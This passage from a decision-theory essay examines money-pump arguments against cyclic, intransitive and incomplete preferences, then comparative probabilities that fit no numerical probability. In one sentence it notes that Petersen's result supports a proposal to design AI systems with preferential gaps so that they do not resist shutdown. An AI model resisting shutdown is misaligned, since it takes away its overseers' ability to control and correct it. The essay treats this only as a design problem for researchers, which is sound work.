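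If the agent pays a fee to swap g for f, it ends up worse off whenever f and g tie. It will therefore pay a small fee only if f does better than g with probability above 1/2. Without a fee, f only needs to be more likely to do better than to do worse. These conditions are the same when there are no ties, as in the three-state cycle, so the pump works there.

Now add a fourth state with probability 0.7, in which all three acts pay the same, and let the original states have probability 0.1 each. The cycle remains, because each act does better than the next with probability 0.2 and worse with probability 0.1. But if trading requires any fee that is due in every state, the new act would be worse with probability 0.8, so the agent refuses every trade.

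The trader can avoid this by waiving the fee in the fourth state. The agent then accepts all three swaps and ends up 1.5 worse off in the first three states and no better off in the fourth, so g dominates its final holding. This requires a contract that depends on which state is true.

Gustafsson suggests a random fee for agents who care only about things that come in discrete amounts, such as whole coins, and it also works here. If an independent lottery decides whether the agent pays 0.5, the new act is worse with probability 0.1 + 0.7q, where q is the chance of paying. This is below 0.2 as long as q is below 1/7. If q is small enough, the fee can be any size, even though the agent would refuse to pay a cent for certain. For example, if q is 5 percent and the fee is a million, the swap improves the payoff with probability 0.19 and worsens it with probability 0.145, so the agent accepts.

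### An agent that looks ahead

The agent in the three-trade pump never thinks about the next offer. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming can refuse. The objection is fair, because losing money to a better-informed trader is no sign of irrationality. So suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance.

The agent can use backward induction, which means predicting its last choice first and working back to the present. If it reached the third offer, it would swap h − 1 for g − 1.5. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with g − 1.5. It would refuse that offer because it prefers to keep f − 0.5, which is better in states 1 and 2. Accepting the first offer thus leads to f − 0.5, and refusing it leads to g. The agent prefers f − 0.5, so it trades once and stops. It has paid 0.5 for an act it prefers to g, and no other result it could have reached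 is better in every state.

In response, *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) introduces a persistent trader, who repeats any offer the agent refuses. Suppose the agent starts with f, and the trader offers h for f, then g for h, then f − 0.5 for g, making three offers in all, counting repeats. Working backwards, the agent finds that accepting the first offer will lead to f − 0.5 and refusing it will lead to g. It prefers f − 0.5, so it makes all three trades and pays 0.5 for the act it started with.

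This version has a weakness. Suppose the agent believes that accepting the first offer would be irrational, and that after one irrational choice it might make others. It might then predict that accepting would leave it with h. Since it prefers g to h, it refuses the first offer, which confirms that accepting would have been irrational. Backward induction excludes this reasoning only by assuming that the agent would still trust its own judgment after making an irrational choice.

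### Paying first

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the fee at the start. The agent again holds f. The trading ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. If it declines every offer, it keeps f without paying anything.

| Stage | The agent can take | Going on leads to | It prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f − 0.5 | g | f − 0.5, which is better in states 1 and 2 |
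| 2 | g | h | g, which is better in states 1 and 3 |
| 3 | h | f | h, which is better in states 2 and 3 |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At stage 3, the agent would take h rather than keep f. At stage 2, it would take g, because declining would lead to h. At stage 1, declining would lead to g, so it takes f − 0.5. The agent knows the whole set-up, yet it pays 0.5 for an act it could have kept by declining every offer.

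Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the agent doesn't need to trust itself after irrational choices. It is enough for the agent to stay rational, and expect to, as long as it has made no irrational choice.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to go on at stage 1. Then the agent would still be rational at stage 2. If it were rational to go on at stage 2 as well, the agent would expect to take h at stage 3. But it prefers g to h, so going on at stage 2 would not be rational. So it would take g at stage 2. But it prefers f − 0.5 to g, so going on at stage 1 would not be rational, which contradicts the assumption.

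The trader can make the loss as large as they like by adding more offers. Suppose the last offer is h for a fee of 0.5, the one before it is g for 1, the one before that is f for 1.5, and so on, with the fee rising by 0.5 for each step back. With 300 offers, the first is to keep f for a fee of 150. The agent accepts it because each offer is better than the next with probability 2/3.

The pump also works on longer cycles, such as the cycle of eleven acts that remains possible when the agent requires a winning probability above 0.9. The trader first offers to let the agent keep its current act for a small fee, then offers the other ten acts in the order of the cycle.

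### Three swaps that the agent accepts in any order

Tom Dougherty devised a money pump that doesn't use backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe it to criticize it, but it suits likely dominance particularly well. Suppose the agent holds one unit each of f, g and h. The three payoffs add up to 6 in every state, so the agent has 6 for certain. It can swap f for h, h for g, and g for f, paying 0.5 per swap.

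| Swap | Change in state 1 | Change in state 2 | Change in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f for h | −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| h for g | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| g for f | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| All three | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Each swap raises the agent's total payoff with probability 2/3, whatever the agent does about the other two. The agent therefore accepts all three and ends up with a certain payoff of 4.5 instead of a certain 6.

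Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that such a pump works only if the agent's preferences for extra units don't depend on how many it already has. This is a strong assumption for most goods and agents. But likely dominance satisfies it if payoffs are sums of money that add up, because adding the same amount to both payoffs never changes which is larger.

They also complain that an agent's choice about one swap might affect its later choices, for instance by making the agent less rational. This is possible, but nothing in likely dominance suggests it.

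The agent would reject the three swaps as a package, since 4.5 is less than 6 in every state, but it accepts each one separately. This conflict lies in the agent's preferences and does not depend on poor foresight.

### Whether past choices should count

When the agent reaches stage 3 of the pump with the fee at the start, it has already declined f − 0.5 and g. The argument assumes that it should choose between h and f as it would if they were the only acts it had ever faced. Gustafsson calls this premise decision-tree separability, which says that what an agent should do depends only on what it can still reach.

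A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that an agent with a memory could take the whole sequence of offers into account. Separability allows the agent to remember its past choices, but not to choose differently because of them when the remaining options and its preferences among them are the same.

Resolute choice does this. A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it, even where it would otherwise choose differently. If it plans to keep f, it declines f − 0.5, then g, then h, and pays nothing. But it is hard to explain how the agent keeps f at stage 3, where it prefers h. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers the possible explanations and rejects them all.

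The agent might act against its preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences are meant to include everything it cares about, so nothing else could favor f. A defender can reply that following the plan gives the agent f, which is better than the f − 0.5 it would otherwise have bought at stage 1. But f − 0.5 is no longer available at stage 3. The alternative is h, which by the agent's own standard will probably turn out better than f.

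The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer prefers h to f. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) similarly describe someone with cyclic preferences over three options who is "frozen" when all three are available, and who may then revise those preferences until the cycle disappears. The agent avoids the money pump this way, but only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticize.

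Adopting a plan might also make it impossible to depart from it, as when someone locks away a credit card. Gustafsson replies that binding oneself is then an additional option at stage 1, which the original problem did not include. A trader could also allow this option but make it costly enough to be unattractive.

Finally, the agent might care about being pumped. Schick suggested that a person could prefer A to B and still refuse to pay for A when they could have had it for free. The outcome "2.5, after paying for what I could have kept" would then differ from the outcome "2.5". This dislike of being pumped must be worth at least 0.5 to stop our agent from taking f − 0.5 at stage 1, because otherwise f − 0.5 still does better than g in two states. A smaller fee would require a stronger dislike. If the fee were only 0.01, the dislike would have to be worth at least 0.99.

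Gustafsson accepts that outcomes must include whatever an agent may reasonably care about. But without a limit on what counts, one could redescribe any pattern of choice to look consistent. He argues that an agent should not care about being pumped for its own sake. At stage 1, the agent already knows it won't keep f, because it would take g at stage 2. It should therefore treat the loss of f like money it has already spent.

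This last step is open to doubt, since f is still available at stage 1 and only the agent's own later preferences prevent the agent from getting it. People also dislike being exploited, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong to. But this defence gives little support to likely dominance as a rule for choosing between acts, because it keeps the rule but makes the outcomes depend on which offers the agent has turned down as well as on the state.

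Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that if an agent loses money in a pump, we should by default fault its way of deciding rather than its preferences. Resolute agents avoid this sort of manipulation, which also gives us some reason to think that rationality requires agents to be resolute.

This reply is appealing for agents in general, because many of us do keep to plans. But while resoluteness helps an agent with these cyclic preferences follow a plan, it doesn't help the agent choose one, because whichever of f, g and h the agent plans for, it prefers one of the others.

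### Rules for choosing from the whole menu

Many defenders of cyclic preferences therefore use a separate rule for menus of three or more options. The usual rule excludes any option if the agent prefers another option on the menu to it, so it excludes f, g and h. The more permissive uncovered-choice rule excludes X only if the agent prefers some Y to X and also prefers Y to everything that it prefers X to.

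The pump with the fee at the start has four possible results, f, g, h and f − 0.5. The rule excludes f − 0.5, because the agent prefers f − 0.5 only to g, and it prefers f to both. The rule allows the other three. For example, it allows f even though the agent prefers h to f, because the agent prefers f to g but doesn't prefer h to g.

The rule gives a sensible answer, but the agent has to reach an allowed result by a series of choices. In the pump with three successive trades, the rule allows h − 1, so the agent may plan to trade twice and stop. But when the third offer comes, the menu contains only h − 1 and g − 1.5. With the original g no longer available, the rule selects g − 1.5, and the agent loses 1.5.

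Fishburn's random mixture has the same problem. It never selects f − 0.5, but if it selects f, the agent must be resolute enough to refuse h at stage 3.

*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends cyclic preferences with a different method, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation. If it can, the agent avoids any option that might lead through permissible choices to a result it would not have chosen from the full menu. Since it would never choose f − 0.5 from the full menu, it declines to pay at stage 1. It then takes g at stage 2, and nobody has exploited it. Unlike a resolute agent, it has not acted against its preferences at a later stage.

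Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies, because the self-regulating agent knows that declining f − 0.5 will lead to g, and it prefers f − 0.5 to g. He reports two answers from Ahmed. The first is that the agent avoids exploitation whether or not its choice conflicts with backward induction. The second is that the agent should choose something it would have chosen from all the available plans, given what it will do later. Gustafsson dismisses the first answer as irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, and he thinks the second assumes what Ahmed needs to prove.

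Both sides can be charged with assuming the conclusion. The proof assumes that at stage 1 the agent should follow its preference between the two results it can expect, f − 0.5 and g, whereas Ahmed's rule takes the full menu into account at that stage. But an agent that declines to pay must still accept g, which it judges will probably turn out worse than f − 0.5.

Gustafsson has another pump, built for self-regulating agents, but it doesn't work against likely dominance. In terms of our acts, a die roll gives the agent f, g or h, each with probability 1/3. Before the roll, the agent can pay 0.5 to end the trading and keep whichever act the die selects. If it doesn't pay, the trader will wait for the roll and then offer to replace the selected act with the one the agent prefers to it, charging 0.75. The agent would accept, so if it declines to pay 0.5, it will pay 0.75 later.

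Either way, the agent has an equal chance of f, g and h. Gustafsson assumes that it would therefore rather pay 0.5 than 0.75, so it pays 0.5 although it could have kept the original gamble for free. But an agent that follows likely dominance compares the two results state by state. Whatever the die shows, swapping afterwards gives a higher payoff with probability 2/3. So the agent declines to pay before the roll, pays 0.75 after it, and ends up with a gamble it prefers to the original. It escapes the pump only because it ignores that the new gamble has the same payoffs as the original, each reduced by 0.75, with the same probabilities.

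Others have tried to argue against cycles without using trades, by claiming that no choice from f, g and h together can satisfy the agent. Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that this version is no better than the original, because parallel objections apply to it. For instance, one can reply that preferences between pairs need not determine how the agent ranks the options when all three are available.

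### From a sure loss to irrational preferences

Suppose that the agent does end up with f − 0.5. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's joint paper sets aside whether this shows that the agent's preferences are irrational. In his book, Gustafsson uses two principles to argue that it does. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation. Whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck, so it doesn't matter that few agents ever meet such a trader.

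One objection is that the agent does nothing wrong at stage 1. It can't make its later self keep f, so f isn't available, and f − 0.5 is the best it can get. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is rational, given the agent's preferences. He directs the argument at the preferences themselves, since only the agent's later preference for h prevents it from keeping f.

Another objection compares the money pump to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players can each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If that doesn't make either player irrational, perhaps a single agent can also reach a bad result through a series of choices without being irrational. But the players in a prisoner's dilemma want different things. The agent in the pump has the same preferences at every stage and makes each later choice knowing all the earlier ones, so we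 would expect it to do better than the two players.

However, a sure loss can't always be a sign of irrationality. Suppose a trader offers an agent one dollar after another without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it must give everything back and pay a penalty. If it does stop, it could have had more by stopping later. An agent that merely likes money is therefore certain to end up with less than it could have had.

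Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain does not by itself show irrationality. He counts only cases in which an agent pays for what it could have kept by refusing every offer. He argues that backward induction can never require an agent to accept all of the infinitely many offers and so incur the penalty.

This restriction also excludes a pump by John Cantwell that otherwise looks convincing. The agent first picks one of three pairs, {f − 0.5, g}, {g − 0.5, h} or {h − 0.5, f}, and then chooses an act from it. In each pair it prefers the act with the fee, so whichever pair it picks, it pays for an act that another pair offers for free. But if it started with f, it may end up with h − 0.5, which it prefers to f, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz see no clear sense in which anyone has exploited it.

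The economist Charles Manski rejects the requirement that choices be consistent across hypothetical situations. He thinks an agent only needs to choose reasonably from the options it actually faces, and he regards any rule that respects both statewise and stochastic dominance as rational. On his view, transitivity has a clear justification only where dominance ranks the acts. This might seem to give a defender of cyclic preferences the reply they need, since it makes the possibility of a money pump irrelevant.

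It doesn't help likely dominance, because the rule violates stochastic dominance. In the first trade of the original pump, for example, the agent gives up g for an act whose payoffs have the same probabilities as g's but are each 0.5 lower. By Manski's standard, this trade alone is enough to reject the rule.

A defender could reply that if f − 0.5 will probably turn out better than g, it shouldn't matter that the list of possible payoffs for f − 0.5 looks worse. The pump is a stronger objection to this defender than to Manski. The defender approves of the trades, but they leave the agent with an act that pays less in every state than the one the agent started with, and likely dominance ranks it below that starting act.

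## Preferences without cycles that are still not a weak order

Money pumps that exploit cycles do not work against an agent whose preferences have none. The agent's preferences may still not be a weak order, either because indifference is not transitive or because the agent cannot compare some acts. Likely dominance produces intransitive indifference if the agent uses a possibility ordering, which ranks events by their most plausible states.

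### Drifting to a dominated act

Suppose that three states are equally plausible and that outcome x is better than y. The letters f, g and h now stand for these acts:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | x | x | y |
| g | y | y | x |
| h | y | x | y |

Act f does better than g in states 1 and 2, and g does better in state 3. Under a possibility ordering, if the three states are equally plausible, any two together are no more plausible than the third, so f ∼ g. The agent is also indifferent between g and h, because h does better in state 2 and g in state 3. But f does better than h in state 1 and equally well in the others, so f dominates h and f ≻ h.

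An agent that holds f doesn't mind swapping it for g, and then g for h. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with h, which is worse than f in one state and better in none. Its preferences allow both swaps but require neither, so a trader cannot rely on the agent to make them. Gustafsson calls this kind of money pump non-forcing.

A small fee doesn't stop the drift. Let x be a payoff of 3 and y a payoff of 1. If the agent pays 0.5 to swap f for g, it receives 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 in states 1, 2 and 3. This is still better than f in state 3, so the agent remains indifferent between keeping f and paying to swap. No fee or bonus below 2 breaks this tie, so Savage's tiny-bonus test for indifference fails here. A bonus can even create a tie. If h pays 0.5 more in every state, it does better than f in states 2 and 3, and the agent no longer prefers f to h.

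Philosophers usually take a tie that persists after a small change to one option as a sign that someone cannot compare the options. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a traveller has no preference between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still has none if the Boston trip costs a dollar. If the traveller were indifferent between the free trips and had transitive preferences, they would prefer the free Austin trip to the Boston trip that costs a dollar. So either the traveller cannot compare the trips, which is called a preferential gap, or the traveller's indifference is not transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which such a test reveals incompleteness. The test doesn't reveal incompleteness in our agent, which can compare every pair of acts.

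Other agents do have gaps in their preferences. Liu (2020), in *Incomplete Preference and Indeterminate Comparative Probabilities*, adapts Savage's axioms to someone who cannot say which of two events is more likely, perhaps for lack of good statistics, and so cannot compare bets on them. Under likely dominance, an agent that cannot say which of [f > g] and [g > f] is more likely cannot compare f with g. Savage considered allowing incomparable acts but suspected that the idea was "a blind alley".

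### From acyclicity to transitivity

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, so it is not enough to defend transitivity. The pump with the fee at the start illustrates this. Suppose the agent holds f and the trader offers f − 0.5, then h, then g. If the agent declines h, it may then take g or keep f. Neither is worse than h, and f is better, so the agent declines h. It declines f − 0.5 for the same reason, and pays nothing.

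Gustafsson has two ways of turning such preferences into a cycle. The simpler one assumes that a small fee always breaks a tie and never overturns a strict preference. Suitable fees then give the cycle f − ε ≻ h, h ≻ g − δ and g − δ ≻ f − ε. Our agent satisfies neither assumption. Gustafsson admits that the assumption about ties partly presupposes transitivity. He replies that if fees don't break a tie, his argument against preferential gaps also applies to it.

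His other method mixes the acts, using three further events that cover all possibilities.

| | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | f | h | g |
| G₂ | h | g | f |
| G₃ | g | f | h |

Given E₁, the agent prefers what G₁ yields to what G₂ yields. Given E₂ or E₃, it is indifferent between the two. Gustafsson assumes that it must then prefer G₁ to G₂. The same reasoning gives G₂ ≻ G₃ and G₃ ≻ G₁, which is a cycle.

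This assumption is stronger than statewise dominance, because f, g and h are themselves acts whose payoffs depend on the state. Suppose the nine combinations of an event and a state are equally plausible. Given E₂, G₂ yields g and G₁ yields h, and g does better than h in state 3. So G₂ does better than G₁ in one of the nine combinations, which is enough for a tie under a possibility ordering, and the cycle never arises. The drawback is that the agent has no preference between G₁ and G₂ beforehand, even though it would prefer G₁ if it learned that E₁ had occurred and would never prefer G₂ whatever it learned. But no trader can use that to force a payment.

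Strict preference can also fail to be transitive without forming a cycle. Suppose the payoffs are those of the original cycle, a = (3, 2, 1), b = (2, 1, 3) and c = (1, 3, 2), but the states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Likely dominance yields a ≻ b and b ≻ c, but a ∼ c. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for this pattern, in which the agent holds a and accepting any offer ends the trading.

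| Stage | The agent can take | Going on leads to | It takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a − 0.5 | b | a − 0.5, which is better in states 1 and 2 |
| 2 | b | c + 0.5 | b, which is better in states 1 and 3 |
| 3 | c + 0.5 | a or c | c + 0.5, which ties with a and is better than c |
| 4 | c | a | either |

The agent pays 0.5 for an act it could have kept. The questionable step is stage 3, where the agent takes c + 0.5 as a precaution. If it continued, it might end up with c, and it could not get anything it prefers to c + 0.5. But if the agent knew it would keep a at stage 4, it would not need this precaution.

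### The money pump for completeness

Gustafsson defends this kind of precaution in his argument that rational preferences have no gaps. The argument works just as well for ties that survive fees, so f and g can serve as the example. An agent that holds f might swap it for g, and then swap g for f − 0.5. The premises are these:

- A gap survives small fees. Gustafsson stipulates that it survives some fee on at least one of the two options, and assumes that it must then survive a fee on the other too.
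- It is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The two swaps together are therefore irrational.
- If a series of choices is irrational although the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- What an agent should do depends only on what it can still reach. Swapping g for f − 0.5 is therefore not irrational, since f is gone and the agent prefers neither of the remaining acts.
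- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The irrational step must then be swapping f for g, and by the last premise that swap is irrational even if the agent would have kept g. So the agent must not give up f for a choice between g and f − 0.5. This is Gustafsson's rule of precaution. It protects the agent from these two swaps, but a longer series of offers still exploits the agent.

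| Stage | The agent can take | Going on leads to | It takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f − 0.5 | f − 1 or g | f − 0.5, which is better than f − 1 and ties with g |
| 2 | f − 1 | g | either |
| 3 | g | f or g − 0.5 | g, which is better than g − 0.5 and ties with f |
| 4 | g − 0.5 | f | either |

At stages 1 and 3, continuing could lead to an outcome worse than the offer but not to one the agent prefers to it. The cautious agent therefore accepts f − 0.5 at once, although it could have kept f by declining every offer. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson also needs backward induction, the possibility of such a series of offers, and his earlier principle that rationality should not depend on luck.

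The rule of precaution is hard to accept for an agent that can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent always breaks ties in favor of what it already holds, and knows this. It will keep f at stage 4, so it seems to run no risk by declining g at stage 3. Gustafsson replies that none of his premises concern what the agent believes about its later choices. To block the argument, one would have to claim that breaking the tie the other way would be irrational, which contradicts the premise that only the options still available matter. The reply is correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on that premise.

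### Breaking ties by what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects that premise for agents with preferential gaps. He proposes that such an agent never choose an option it finds strictly worse than one it has already turned down.

This policy stops the drift. After swapping f for g, the agent has turned down f, so it will not take h or f − 0.5, both of which are worse than f. In the pump for completeness, it can safely decline f − 0.5 at stage 1, because it will then refuse f − 1 at stage 2. At stage 3 it may take g. If it declines g, it will refuse g − 0.5 at stage 4 and keep f. So it ends up with f or g and pays nothing.

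The policy is a limited form of resolute choice because it only requires Thornley's agent to break ties in a particular way, whereas a resolute agent with cyclic preferences has to act against a preference. Thornley shows that the policy never conflicts with a strict preference if the agent knows the offers in advance, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences.

Suppose the agent can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires Z. In that case the agent cannot prefer Y to Z, because Z would then also be worse than X, by transitivity, and the agent would not have gone on.

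The proof doesn't cover a, b and c, because a ≻ b and b ≻ c but a ∼ c. If an agent with these preferences has unwisely swapped a for c and can then choose b, the policy forbids b, although the agent prefers b to c. The policy still defeats the four-stage pump built for these preferences. After turning down b, the agent refuses both c + 0.5 and c because it prefers b to either. It keeps a and never has to act against a strict preference.

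How much the pumps establish therefore depends on whether an agent may use its past choices to break ties.

| Condition | Preferences that violate it | If only reachable options count | If past choices may break ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | f ≻ g ≻ h ≻ f | the agent pays | it avoids paying only by acting against a strict preference |
| Transitivity of strict preference | a ≻ b ≻ c ∼ a | it pays, given precaution | it pays nothing |
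| Transitivity of indifference | f ∼ g ∼ h, f ≻ h | it may drift, and pays given precaution if its ties survive fees | it neither drifts nor pays |
| Completeness | a gap between f and g | it pays, given precaution | it pays nothing |

The argument for acyclicity is the only one in which the agent faces a hard choice in both columns. The other arguments work only if the agent treats a tie as if nothing could settle it, and a capable agent has no reason to do that when a rule with no downside prevents the loss. Gustafsson can still call the turned-down option a sunk cost, but that is a reason not to let it override a preference, and the agent has no preference between the tied options.

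### A general result on incomplete preferences

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a policy of this kind works in a large class of decision problems. He wanted to defend Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps in designing AI systems that do not resist shutdown.

Petersen builds on Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency, not completeness or transitivity. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one returns to its start. Bradley's rule for choosing from a menu, Strong Maximality, first excludes any option if the agent prefers another to it, and then any option the agent finds exactly as good as an excluded one.

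Whether our agent is consistent depends on whether we treat its ties as indifference or as gaps in its preferences. If they are indifference, the chain f ≻ h ≽ g ≽ f returns to f despite containing a strict preference. Bradley's rule then excludes h because of f, g because it ties with h, and f because it ties with g, so no act is left to choose. If the ties are gaps, the agent is consistent and the rule excludes only h. The agent makes the same choices between pairs on either description, so it can reasonably treat its ties as gaps and keep "indifferent" for acts that are equally good in every state. Treating ties as gaps also makes the preferences over a, b and c consistent.

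Under Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers at each point the plans still open to it that Bradley's rule allows, and picks any that was not strictly worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a result it finds worse than another it could have planned for. The proof covers losses that the agent's preferences merely permit as well as losses they make unavoidable.

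For an agent that simply picks the best plan at each point, the proof with chance events requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this restriction for an agent that uses backward induction, but that agent does need the memory, because Bradley's rule alone can lead it to a worse result. A resolute agent avoids worse results because it sticks to the plan it chose at the start.

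Petersen also considers whether following the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences, an effect he calls trammelling. He argues that an agent that foresees all its options chooses among whole plans, and that the set of acceptable plans doesn't shrink. But suppose the agent chooses g over f, expecting no further choices, and is then unexpectedly offered f − 0.5 in exchange for g. The rule now requires it to refuse, although it cannot compare f − 0.5 with g. Petersen proves that such effects are limited. If the options fall into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes, at least one option from each class remains permissible.

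Likely dominance does not meet this last condition. The acts (3, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 3) both dominate (1, 3, 1), so each is comparable with that act, but they tie with each other. The acts therefore do not divide into such classes, and the limit on trammelling does not carry over to our agent, although the protection against losses does.

### Does the policy complete the preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate incomplete preferences with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. The preferences among f, h and g have the same pattern. No utility function fits it, because anchovy would need the same utility as both of the others. They argue that agents with such preferences follow dominated strategies, the claim Petersen set out to refute.

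In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the agent in effect completes its preferences at the start. It picks an acceptable plan and then acts as though it had complete preferences favoring it. Petersen had compared this to a mule that cannot choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same menu again.

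A similar dispute arose under Wentworth and Lorell's essay. A critic claimed that Thornley's policy makes an agent indistinguishable from one with complete preferences, because a utility maximizer could have produced any single sequence of its actions. Thornley answered with an agent that swaps f for g, swaps g back for f, and then refuses to swap f for g + 0.5. The critic replied that a maximizer that likes f best could do the same, because it doesn't have to take the shortest route to f.

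The critic is right about single sequences of choices, but one can explain any such sequence by assigning the highest utility to its final outcome. Choices from different menus are more informative. Offered f, g and f − 0.5, our agent may pick f on one occasion and g on another. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would do this only if it were indifferent between f and g, in which case it would always choose g over f − 0.5. Our agent may choose f − 0.5 when offered only that and g, so the policy doesn't make its preferences complete. A narrower form of Wentworth's worry remains, because once the agent has settled on a plan, someone who must live with its conduct gains little from knowing that it could have settled on another.

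Critics in the same discussion also argued that gaps are costly when chance is involved. They proposed that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it yields something better in some state and never yields something worse, with incomparable results counting as "not worse". Thornley replied that this principle creates cycles. Treat f and g as incomparable, and toss a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
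|---|---|---|
| g | g | g |
| L | g − 0.5 | f + 0.5 |
| f | f | f |
| M | f − 0.5 | g + 0.5 |

The proposed principle requires the agent to prefer g to L, L to f, f to M and M to g. This cycle would make the agent vulnerable to a money pump, so an agent with gaps has good reason to reject the principle.

Other objections to gaps don't involve trades. Suppose someone judges jobs by pay and free time, and gives pay anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of the weight. Compared with her present job, one offer is 2 points worse on pay and 4 better on free time, and another is 4 better on pay and 2 worse on free time. Each offer is worse than her present job on some of these weightings, so she prefers neither to it. But a coin toss between the offers is on average 1 point better on both pay and free time, so the toss is better on every weighting. She would then prefer the toss to her present job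 without preferring either of its possible results to that job.

A principle called Negative Dominance forbids this. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that preferences with gaps of this common kind cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under that axiom, mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change the preference between them. Likely dominance satisfies Negative Dominance because it never favors a gamble that does better in no state, but it does this by disregarding averages.

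This indifference to averages can lead our agent to take a worse gamble even in a single choice. A coin decides which of two closed boxes contains a ticket for f and which a ticket for g, and someone then adds 0.5 to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of f and g as the right one, plus 0.5. But whichever way the coin lands, the two tickets tie and the extra 0.5 doesn't break the tie, so the agent doesn't mind taking the right box. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that it must prefer the left. Thornley's policy doesn't help here, because the agent has not turned anything down yet.

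## When a ranking of events fits no probability

In the earlier example, the agent's preferences among f, g and h formed a cycle, but its beliefs were coherent, since it considered the three states equally likely. Judgments of likelihood can also be faulty. Suppose an explorer knows that one of three islands hides a treasure. She thinks the first island is more likely than the second, the second more likely than the third, and the third more likely than the first.

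Suppose a ticket on an event pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A trader can then use the familiar money pump on the explorer. She swaps a ticket on the first island for one on the third, then for one on the second, then for one on the first again, and pays a cent each time. All the tickets have the same two possible payoffs, so we cannot attribute her loss to how she weighs large gains against small ones, though we could with likely dominance.

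Numbers can still describe such judgments. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Fishburn 1983) gives axioms that do not require full transitivity and that yield a number for each pair of events, positive exactly when the first event is judged more probable than the second. If a further independence axiom holds, this number is the difference between two ordinary probabilities.

A comparative probability is transitive, so an agent that has one does not make the explorer's mistake. For some time, it was not known whether such an agent could still make a subtler one. Bruno de Finetti, who had introduced the conditions for comparative probability in 1931, conjectured in 1949 that any ranking that meets them on a finite set of states matches some numerical probability. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts that de Finetti was answering his friend George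 Polya, who thought that numbers should play little role in modelling belief. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved the conjecture.

### Five states without a probability

A probability P fits a ranking of events if P(A) ≥ P(B) exactly when A ≽ B. With four or fewer states, some probability fits every comparative probability. With five, this can fail. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, reproduce the 1959 example, here with the states named a to e. It contains four judgments:

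- {a, c} is more likely than {d}.
- {a, d} is more likely than {b, c}.
- {c, d} is more likely than {a, e}.
- {b, e} is more likely than {a, c, d}.

If a probability fitted them, then, writing a for the probability of state a and so on, we would have

a + c > d,
a + d > b + c,
c + d > a + e,
b + e > a + c + d.

The left sides and the right sides both add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e. This sum would have to be greater than itself, so no probability fits the ranking.

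It is less obvious that a comparative probability can contain all four judgments. One construction gives a, b, c, d and e weights of 3, 6, 4, 7 and 8, and ranks events by their total weight. The two events in each judgment then tie, at weights of 7, 10, 11 and 14 for the four judgments. The construction breaks these ties in the direction the judgments require. Every other tied pair, such as {a, b, c} and {b, d}, comes from adding the same states to both events in one of these four pairs, and its tie is broken the same way. This settles every tie among the 32 events. No three events have the same weight, so breaking the ties cannot create a cycle. Adding an event disjoint from both sides never changes a comparison.

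The agent is therefore very close to having a probability. Dividing the weights by 28 gives a probability that turns some of the agent's strict judgments into ties and agrees with the rest. Conder and Slinko call such a ranking "almost representable". Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, notes that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also gave a six-state example that no probability fits even in this weaker sense.

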